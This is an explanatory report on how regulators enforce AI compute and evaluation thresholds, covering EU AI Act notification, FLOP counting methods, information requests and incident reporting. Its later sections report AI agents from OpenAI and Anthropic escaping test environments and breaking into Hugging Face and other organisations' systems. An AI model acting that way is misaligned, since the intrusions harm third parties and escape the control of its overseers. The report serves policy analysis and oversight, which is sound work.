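# How AI regulators enforce compute and evaluation thresholds: capacity, incentives and capture

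## The thresholds in law and the bodies that enforce them

The European Union, South Korea and several US states have passed laws that put extra duties on companies that develop the most powerful AI models, such as assessing the dangers, publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents. Most of these laws identify the models by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the extra duties apply to a model or its developer. China instead requires developers to pass a test before they open a service to the public.

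To enforce a threshold, an official has to learn that a model has crossed it, obtain the relevant documents, check them, and act if something is wrong. Most of the laws and powers for doing this are very new. California's law applies from 1 January 2026, the EU's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026, and New York's law from 1 January 2027.

### What training computation measures

A developer trains a model by running large amounts of text, code or images through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. Each adjustment requires many floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Training computation is the total number of FLOPs used in training.

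Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a sense of the scale. One Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week that comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore equals some 53,000 of these chips at full speed for a week, or about a thousand of them for a year, and California's 10^26 equals ten times as much. (Real chips never run at full speed for long, so real training runs need more of them.)

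The laws count the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP). This is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a machine works. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, spells out the abbreviation as operations per second.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, grants that regulating models by capability would be more direct than regulating them by training compute. But developers often discover a model's capabilities only after they have trained it, or even after release, while compute can be known earlier. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate, that an outsider such as the cloud company renting out the chips can check it, and that it rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. Scaling laws link compute to capability. They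 describe the observed regularity that models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, which tends to go with greater ability.

California's threshold is ten times the EU's. Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the EU threshold and a fifth of California's. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would go from the EU threshold to California's in about 20 months.

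Nobody in this debate thinks training compute is an exact proxy. Heim and Koessler want it only as a first filter, with closer tests determining the safeguards. Ansari (2026) is more critical in *Beyond Training*. Developers can now get more out of a model after training by letting it reason longer, sample many answers or use tools, and the threshold regimes that Ansari reviews do not address this computation. A capability that once took 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation on each answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but it is hard to dispute that computation after training can reduce the training a capability requires, so a filter based on training compute will miss some models that matter.

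Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of July 2026), crossing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model is one of the "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it can amend the threshold itself. In California, by contrast, a state department can only recommend new definitions, which the legislature has to adopt, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

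### Evaluation thresholds

Compute thresholds mostly determine who is covered. To judge whether a covered model is safe enough, the law relies on evaluation thresholds, which are test results or capability levels that trigger a duty or determine whether a model may be released. The state can set the level or leave that to the developer, and China, California and the EU have each taken a different approach.

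China's authorities set the pass mark themselves, as the percentage of test questions a model must handle acceptably. This makes the regulator's job fairly mechanical, provided the questions measure something important.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, requires large developers to write and publish a safety framework stating which capabilities they treat as dangerous and what safeguards they require. The statute defines the harms to be covered. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, these include contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people or to $1 billion in damage, expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model's escape from its developer's control. Each company decides at what point a capability becomes dangerous, but it is legally bound to follow its framework once published. A regulator therefore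 has to show that the company broke its own commitments, which is simple when they are precise but becomes nearly impossible when they are vague.

The EU requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*), but it sets no level. This is the most flexible of the three approaches, because the standard changes as testing methods improve. It is also the most demanding for the enforcer, who has to know the state of the art well enough to argue that a company fell short of it. The Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, gives both sides a more concrete standard to refer to, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed it.

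### Who enforces the rules, and what they have done

In the EU, the enforcer is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that day on, models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

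In California, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. For a company of that size, the gap would be very large even if a court found dozens of violations.

The AI Office used its new powers within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. He runs a firm that represents developers before the Office, so he was well placed to know. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

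The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again after their AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission wrote to both companies on 6 November to ask how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press.

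No penalty is publicly known to have resulted from any of this. In mid-October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had not established a breach or imposed a sanction. In late November, three civil society groups, along with members of the European Parliament and researchers, were still urging EU leaders to move on from questions to evaluations, market removal and fines, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

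The table sets the EU beside the other regimes. A dash means unconfirmed, not none.

| Regime | Threshold | Enforcing body | Start date | Maximum penalty | Formal action to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | 10^25 FLOP (presumption), or designation by the Commission | AI Office | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information since August 2026; no fine known |
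| California: SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Attorney General | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | – |
| New York: RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Attorney General, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None; not yet in force |
| Illinois: S.B. 315 | – | – | Approved by June 2026 | – | – |
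| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, with further criteria | Ministry of Science and ICT | 22 January 2026 | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) | No fines during a grace period of at least a year |
| China: Interim Measures on generative AI | No compute threshold; pass marks in a test before filing | Cyberspace Administration of China | 15 August 2023 | No fine of its own; suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws | Has processed filings for hundreds of services |

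Older descriptions of the New York law give fines of $10 million and $30 million, which come from the bill before the governor negotiated it down. The table has an empty cell for California, but Virkkunen told reporters that several American states were investigating. She did not say which ones or under what law.

CSIS notes that Illinois's S.B. 315 requires evaluation by an outside party. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, and New York dropped its version after fierce opposition. In both states, developers now only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

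The table does not include the US federal government. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but it has since been revoked.

### Why the testing institutes are not regulators

Two of the best-known public bodies in this field, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are also missing. They are state testing institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models, often before release, but cannot punish developers.

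Unlike a regulator, CAISI and UK AISI depend on companies' consent. Under Article 101, a developer can be fined for refusing to give the AI Office access to a model for an evaluation. CAISI, by contrast, works through voluntary agreements. According to CSIS, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in these agreements in 2026. After Anthropic's Mythos model had shown that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, the White House considered a compulsory review before release that spring, but its June order set up only a voluntary scheme. UK AISI likewise has no statutory power to demand access to a model or penalise a refusal.

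The US government still has power over these companies. In the same month, CSIS reports, it used an export control directive to bar non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The directive was coercive, but it came from trade law and did not give CAISI the power to hold developers to a threshold.

The institutes still matter to enforcement because they have skills that a regulator may lack. Their test reports can be evidence, but another body must have the authority to act on them.

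### From finding a model to punishing a breach

Enforcing a threshold takes five steps: find, ask, test, judge, punish. Each depends on the one before.

A regulator has to find out which models are covered. In the EU, developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing a covered model, so the system relies first on developers to declare their own models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical means of checking that the reported computation is accurate or that companies have disclosed every relevant training run. The AI Office does have one channel for whistleblowers and another for firms that build on someone else's model, both of which the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

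Next, the regulator needs documents and answers. The AI Office can formally demand information, and a company that gives a false or misleading reply can be fined. California relies more on mandatory reporting. Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

Documents show only what the developer chose to measure. The AI Act lets the AI Office obtain access to a model and evaluate it, while SB 53 leaves testing to the developer.

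In the EU, the Commission decides whether the facts amount to a breach, after sending the company its preliminary findings and hearing its reply. In California, the Attorney General has to persuade a court that there was a breach.

The AI Office can fine a developer and can also ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or raise the fine.

As far as is publicly known, the AI Office has used its formal powers only to make requests. There are several proposed explanations for why practice lags behind the law, both there and elsewhere.

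Regulators may fail to enforce thresholds because they lack the skilled staff, money, computing power and model access to check a developer's claims themselves. Their incentives may also discourage enforcement, since losing a big case is publicly humiliating, while a case never opened goes unnoticed. A third possible cause is political pressure, which is quite open in the United States, where a presidential order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A fourth is regulatory capture, in which the industry steers the rules, or how they are applied, towards its interests and away from the public's.

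The last explanation, which the AI Office itself gives, is that the slow start is deliberate. The Office calls technical compliance dialogues, its informal talks with developers, "a first tool of choice", and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. This is a plausible explanation for the first four months of questions, but it will become less plausible if the answers are inadequate and no evaluation follows.

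## Finding the models that cross a compute threshold

A regulator can't tell exactly how much computation went into training an AI model by examining the finished model. Training happens in data centres, often on another continent from the regulator, and only the developer has the full record. Because the laws rely on developers to declare their own models, the regulator needs developers to count their computation correctly and needs a way to notice when they don't.

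### The EU procedure

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Classification ultimately depends on capabilities, so a model that can only play chess or transcribe speech does not count, however much compute its training took. If a general-purpose model's training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

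A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs and reserve the chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run starts, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A developer with a lower estimate must keep counting, even after release, because any further training it does adds to the model's total. The notification must give the computation in FLOP to two significant figures and describe how the developer arrived at the number. If developers follow these rules, the AI Office learns of a new model while it is still in training, which for the largest models can be months before the public does.

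A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it must send the argument with the notification and bears the burden of proof. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished, and strongly advises adding details such as the number of parameters and the training techniques. A model with high-impact capabilities stays in the category even if the developer has added safeguards such as filters. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but they can return if the facts change or the developer's information turns out to have been misleading.

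This right to object may become more important over time. The Commission accepts that the level of "the most advanced models" rises each year, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until someone amends it. The developer of a model just above the threshold therefore has a stronger case for exemption each year, and the AI Office would have to examine each case individually.

If the Commission designates a model below the threshold, the duties start when the developer is told of the decision, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold that the developer failed to report. The duties then apply from the day the model crossed the threshold, and the developer risks a fine for not reporting it. The European Commission says it has been able to make these decisions since 2 August 2025, a year before it could fine anyone.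 Developers who already had a covered model in training on that day had two weeks to report it.

Article 52(6) of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has published the list or which models are on it. According to Mondaq, the Commission has also not named the companies that received its first formal requests for information.

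A public list would help with enforcement as well as transparency. Rival developers, researchers and firms that build on these models often have a good idea of how large a model is, so they could notice if one was missing from the list. Without a list, they can still complain or send a tip, but they don't know whether the AI Office already has the model on file.

### Counting the operations

The European Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the main training run, any fine-tuning (later training on a smaller, more specialised dataset) and producing artificial training data that the developer keeps private. The count excludes safety tests, failed experiments whose results the developer throws away, and training helper models that score the main model's answers. An operation counts the same whether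 the chip calculates with many digits or few.

Developers can choose their method, and the guidelines describe two. The architecture-based method uses the design of the model. For many large language models, the total is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six comes from what happens to each token. As it passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which makes six per parameter per token. The formula holds for "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, it gives too high a total unless P counts only the parameters in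 use.

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the top speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that top speed the chips reached. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so U is well below 100%.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, shows how the two compare. The model is old, but Meta published the relevant figures, which is rare for models of this size. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total by architecture is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

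Meta also reported about 30.8 million hours of work on Nvidia H100 chips. The European Commission gives the H100's top speed as 989 trillion operations per second, and at that speed the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The actual total depends on utilisation.

| Method | Assumption | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
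| Hardware | 35% utilisation | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Hardware | 40% utilisation | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Hardware | 50% utilisation | 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

A utilisation of 35 to 40% is realistic for a run of this size, and within that range the methods agree fairly well. The last row uses the 50% that the Commission assumes in its own worked examples, and there the result is about 45% higher than the estimate by architecture. For Llama this makes no difference, since all four figures are far above 10^25. (It is also far below California's 10^26 on every row.)

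The European Commission accepts a compute estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold of 10^25, may therefore have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 leaves it unclear whether the model crosses the threshold. A developer whose estimate falls just short has nothing to notify, so the AI Office may never see the calculations that most need checking.

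Developers can also miscount the compute used for artificial training data. The guidelines give the example of a developer that generates 100 samples with a model and trains on the best ten. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the ten. Generating a sample takes only a forward pass, which uses about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training. If the samples are equally long and the same model writes them and learns from them, generating the 100 samples takes 200 units of computation and training takes 60. A developer that forgot the 90 rejected samples would count 80 units instead of 260, less than a third of the true figure and far outside the 30% margin. This could happen without bad faith, because a company may keep its records of generated data separately from its training records.

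### What a regulator can check without the developer

Outsiders can make the same estimates if they know enough of the inputs. When a developer publishes a model, anyone can count its parameters, but the number of training tokens usually still has to come from the developer. For a closed model, outsiders have to guess the number of parameters too. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be above it, so specialists could not classify more than a third of the candidates. Outside estimates are useful for flagging models that look too large to be missing from the AI Office's files, but they would be weak evidence against a developer who disputed them.

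The records of cloud companies are more promising. To bill customers, these companies already record how many chips each one rented, of what type and for how long. Those are three of the four inputs in the hardware formula, and a regulator could often do without the fourth, utilisation. A cloud bill for the 30.8 million chip-hours in the Llama example would place the model above 10^25 FLOP at any utilisation over 9%. At 40% utilisation, the threshold corresponds to about seven million H100-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a month, and a customer of that size is hard to overlook.

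*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes such records as usable today but incomplete. They don't cover companies that train in their own data centres, and when a customer divides its work among several providers, none of them sees the total. Requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities would help establish who is using the compute, but not how much they use across providers. The EU faces a further difficulty because many of the largest training runs take place in the United States. The AI Act applies to a foreign developer that sells in Europe, but the company that rents it the chips may have no connection with Europe.

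The same paper reviews methods that use physical signs to detect AI training. In one set of experiments, software that analysed power use, network traffic and chip activity recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs under cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested the method against a customer who disguises the work. Electricity meters are less precise. They easily reveal a large computing facility, but climate simulations also draw a lot of power for weeks, and no published study has measured how often a meter-based alarm would be false. I would not expect a regulator to win a case on such evidence, but it could be a reason to start asking questions.

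The most ambitious proposal is to count operations on the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner could falsify their readings. According to estimates in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a tamper-resistant meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take about four more years for enough chips to carry one. If work had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, regulators could rely on these meters sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

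Belfield's proposal depends less on new chips. Auditors would receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres, and could check the reports by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. He would combine this with inspections and a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique number. The registry would also help enforce limits on chip exports. Auditors would learn only whether a chip was in use, so companies could not easily object that the checks exposed their secrets.

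### How many models will cross the thresholds

Finding models is easier when there are few of them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at around 20 at the end of 2024, with none known above 10^26. The lack of known models above 10^26 is a little surprising, because fourfold annual growth in training compute from GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2023 would have brought the largest model to 10^26 by about the middle of 2024. Either growth was slower than that or some developer passed 10^26 without disclosing it, and the public record does not show which.

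The number of models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is growing quickly. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models looked set to pass it in the coming months. Belfield considers a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP possible by 2030, which would be 20,000 times the EU threshold and 2,000 times California's. His projection assumes that developers can keep finding the money and electricity, and a run of this size would need hundreds of billions of dollars and about five gigawatts.

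The Commission could raise the threshold. Its Joint Research Centre worked with a pool of outside experts until June 2025, and one of the six resulting studies deals with training-compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025). Erben and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises a report on an internal Commission note. Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

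There is a reasonable case for waiting to raise the threshold. Companies plan training runs far ahead and want to know which rules will apply, and a higher threshold would exempt some fairly capable models from the duties altogether. But a low threshold leaves staff less time to examine the handful of models at the frontier, because each additional model brings a notification to read and possibly an objection to assess.

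### Why the count says less than it used to

The threshold made most sense when developers improved their models mainly by pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that this stage is becoming less central. One constraint is the supply of good text. He cites an estimate that the world has around 300 trillion tokens of it, and leading models were already using about 15 trillion. Several large companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pretraining runs, though he acknowledges that people in the field disagreed about this. Meanwhile, models kept improving by other means.

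One of these is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and its developer strengthens whatever earned a good score. Caputo worried that the Act's phrase about cumulative training computation would have to be read very broadly to cover the newer methods. The European Commission has since broadened the reading somewhat, and its guidelines count any computation that directly adjusts the parameters, at any stage of training. Reinforcement learning still makes computation a weaker proxy for ability, because the observed link between the two comes largely from pretraining. An operation spent on reinforcement learning may add much more ability in one field, such as programming, and hardly any in another, so two models with the same total can differ more than they once did. The total is also harder to calculate, since 6 × P × D does not include the many attempts that a model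 makes before it learns from any of them.

Computation at run time, which the training count excludes, can also vary after release. A developer or customer can get a more capable system from the same model by paying for longer reasoning, but the training compute recorded in the AI Office's files stays the same.

The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold is supposed to deal with such cases. Caputo doubts that it can do much, because an office with scarce resources cannot examine every general-purpose model. He expects the compute figure to act as a cut-off in practice, even though the Act treats it as a presumption. The reported priorities for 2026 fit his prediction, since the same note that included the threshold review listed work on the systemic-risk criteria among the matters to postpone. The Commission can still designate models under the criteria in the Act's annex,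 but it has less detailed guidance for choosing them.

Some legal definitions also leave it unclear how to count later training, or how to treat a model that a developer builds from an older one. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators count more of this work and account for how much computation such techniques save. Legislators could also tie the threshold to performance. An early draft of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This definition would have kept up with more efficient training, but someone would have had to measure performance before deciding whether the law applied. Compute thresholds are appealing because they avoid that step.

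### The US reporting rule and South Korea's law

The United States was the first country to try a reporting rule of this kind. Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report, and its threshold of 10^26 operations applied only until the secretary did so, as Pistillo and Villalobos explain. Belfield groups the companies' obligations into four: notifying the government before a frontier training run, describing their physical and digital security, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests.

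The data-centre reporting requirement is the most relevant to finding models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it applied to clusters with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second and fast internal connections. A cluster of that speed has roughly 100,000 H100 chips and would reach the 10^26 threshold in under twelve days at full speed, or in about a month at 40% utilisation. The government could thus have compared companies' reports of clusters with their reports of models. If a company declared such a cluster but no model, officials would have had reason to ask whether it had trained one that it should have reported. The EU's notification procedure has no second set of reports to check against.

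The same paper concludes that the order showed compute-based reporting to be workable. That seems to overstate the evidence, since no model was publicly known to have crossed the threshold by the end of 2024 and the order was revoked in January 2025. At most, the government learned that it could set up a reporting process. It had no chance to find out whether a company would report a large model it preferred not to disclose, or whether officials would notice if the company didn't.

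South Korea's AI Basic Act uses the same figure, but the number of models it covers is unconfirmed. Because of the grace period, developers face no fines until at least 22 January 2027.

Even after that, the Ministry of Science and ICT will have little to threaten them with. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At only one dollar per chip-hour, the run would cost $70 million, and the largest possible fine, roughly $20,000, would be about 0.03% of that.

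## Obtaining documents and answers from developers

Once a regulator knows that a model crosses a compute threshold, it has to find out whether the developer is meeting its duties. The developer holds most of the evidence, such as test results, security plans and incident records.

### What Article 91 allows

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, including how it developed the model, and give it to the AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand these documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the company, according to the Commission's *Article 91*. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for an incorrect,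 incomplete or misleading answer.

Requests can be simple or made by formal decision. Mondaq describes the difference for AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot built by the company that made the underlying model. Answering a simple request is voluntary, but a company that gives an incorrect or misleading answer risks a fine. When the request is made by decision, an incomplete answer can also lead to a fine.

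For the models themselves, it is less clear whether a company can be fined for ignoring a first request. The letters of August 2026 were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. If a company ignores such a letter, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it does not answer that one, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mondaq reads the Act more strictly and warns of fines for ignoring any request about a general-purpose model. The Commission has not had to show which reading it would defend, since the companies it wrote to about safety have reportedly answered.

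A false answer carries the same maximum fine as a breach of the safety duties, so a company gains little by lying to hide a breach. But it could gain time by staying silent because, according to Euractiv, the regulator can punish a misleading reply at once and silence only after a second letter. A delay of a few months matters because the developer may have released another model by then.

### The requests of August 2026

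The Commission has not published the exact date of its first letters, but it must have sent them between 24 and 26 August. Commissioner Virkkunen told Euractiv in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a spokesman confirmed the requests to the news service MLex the same day. This fits Mätzler's date of 24 August but rules out Mondaq's date of 29 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the AI Act that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes.

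The Commission sent one set of letters, on safety and security, to developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they protect their computers and buildings to prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen explained in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the Commission included guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. The Commission was still helping companies comply while it checked whether they did.

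The other set dealt with copyright. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model, but many had published only a sketchy summary or none. The Commission wrote to companies that had not published the official form or had not responded to its informal questions about copyright.

The Commission's safety and copyright letters probably went to more than 30 companies in total, although Euractiv and Mondaq both give that figure for the copyright letters alone. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, spoke of more than 30 companies "in two main areas", according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. In October Virkkunen gave separate figures of about ten companies for safety and about 20 for copyright.

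The Commission at first refused to name any of them because, Regnier said, these were only simple requests and the dialogue with all companies was continuing. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. She had told Euractiv in August that the safety letters did not go to every developer, because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. A developer that talks to the AI Office informally may therefore avoid a formal request, but outsiders can't tell which companies did so.

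### What the companies answered

According to ECO, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that by 9 November the companies had answered the safety questions and the AI Office was analysing the replies. That date was eleven weeks after the first letters. Neither the Commission nor the companies have published the answers, so outsiders cannot judge how complete they were. The number of companies that have replied to the copyright letters is unconfirmed.

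The Commission meanwhile asked two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, for more information. In mid-October, Euronews reported that the Commission considered what they had volunteered about their agents' break-ins insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, describes the AI Office as investigating both companies. That was true in the everyday sense, but three weeks later, when Virkkunen announced the further questions of 6 November, she still spoke of opening investigations as a possible next step. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had happened and which models had behaved in this way.

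By early December the Commission had announced neither a formal investigation nor an evaluation of its own in response to the companies' answers. But its second round of questions suggests that it had read the answers and found them incomplete.

### How signing the Code of Practice changes the scrutiny

Developers who sign the Code of Practice send the AI Office more documents without being asked. Under the Code's safety chapter, they submit their safety framework and a report on each covered model through EU SEND, a secure European Commission platform. Developers who have not signed must still report their models and any serious incidents, but the AI Office has to request most other documents.

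Developers that sign the Code get friendlier treatment. EUbusiness reported that the AI Office promised to work closely with developers, "in particular those who adhere" to the Code, during the first year of the duties. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. It told other developers to expect more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office would know less about how they comply.

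Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The Commission suggests that such developers compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the differences.

Refusing to sign the code of practice may help Meta. The AI Office can hold a signatory to specific commitments, but to show that Meta fell short it has to argue from the Act's general wording about the state of the art. Meta may face more questions than signatories do, but a violation may still be harder to prove. The Commission has the same power to demand documents from signatories and non-signatories, so the extra questions are the main pressure it can apply to Meta at this stage.

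There is little evidence yet of how differently the AI Office treats the two groups. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code and still received formal requests in August and further questions in November, so signing does not exempt a company from such requests. It is unconfirmed whether Meta or xAI received a letter. Meta would be an obvious recipient, since Borak lists its models among those involved in the summer's hacking incidents.

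### How the EU learned of the July 2026 incidents

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code sets specific deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These are counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

The first big test of this duty came in July 2026. On 9 July, OpenAI began evaluating how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. According to Hardwareluxx, the models found a previously unknown flaw in software that connected their closed test environment to outside code libraries, used it to reach the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

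Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and that the company had informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI publicly identified its own models as responsible five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Anthropic then searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, and disclosed them on 30 July. The test environments should have had no connection to the internet, but someone had set them up wrongly. The models got in through weak passwords and through connections that required no login.

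Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them of these incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI later said it had discovered its incident on 20 July, the day before its announcement, so by its own account it told the Commission almost at once. But by then the attack had been public for four days because the victim had disclosed it. Anthropic could not have reported its three cases while it was unaware of them, and it looked only after a competitor's accident. A deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident puts no pressure on the developer to look for one.

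Lawyers disagree about whether the companies had to report the break-in. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that this exemption probably covers the break-in. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, also doubts that OpenAI had to submit its report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market.

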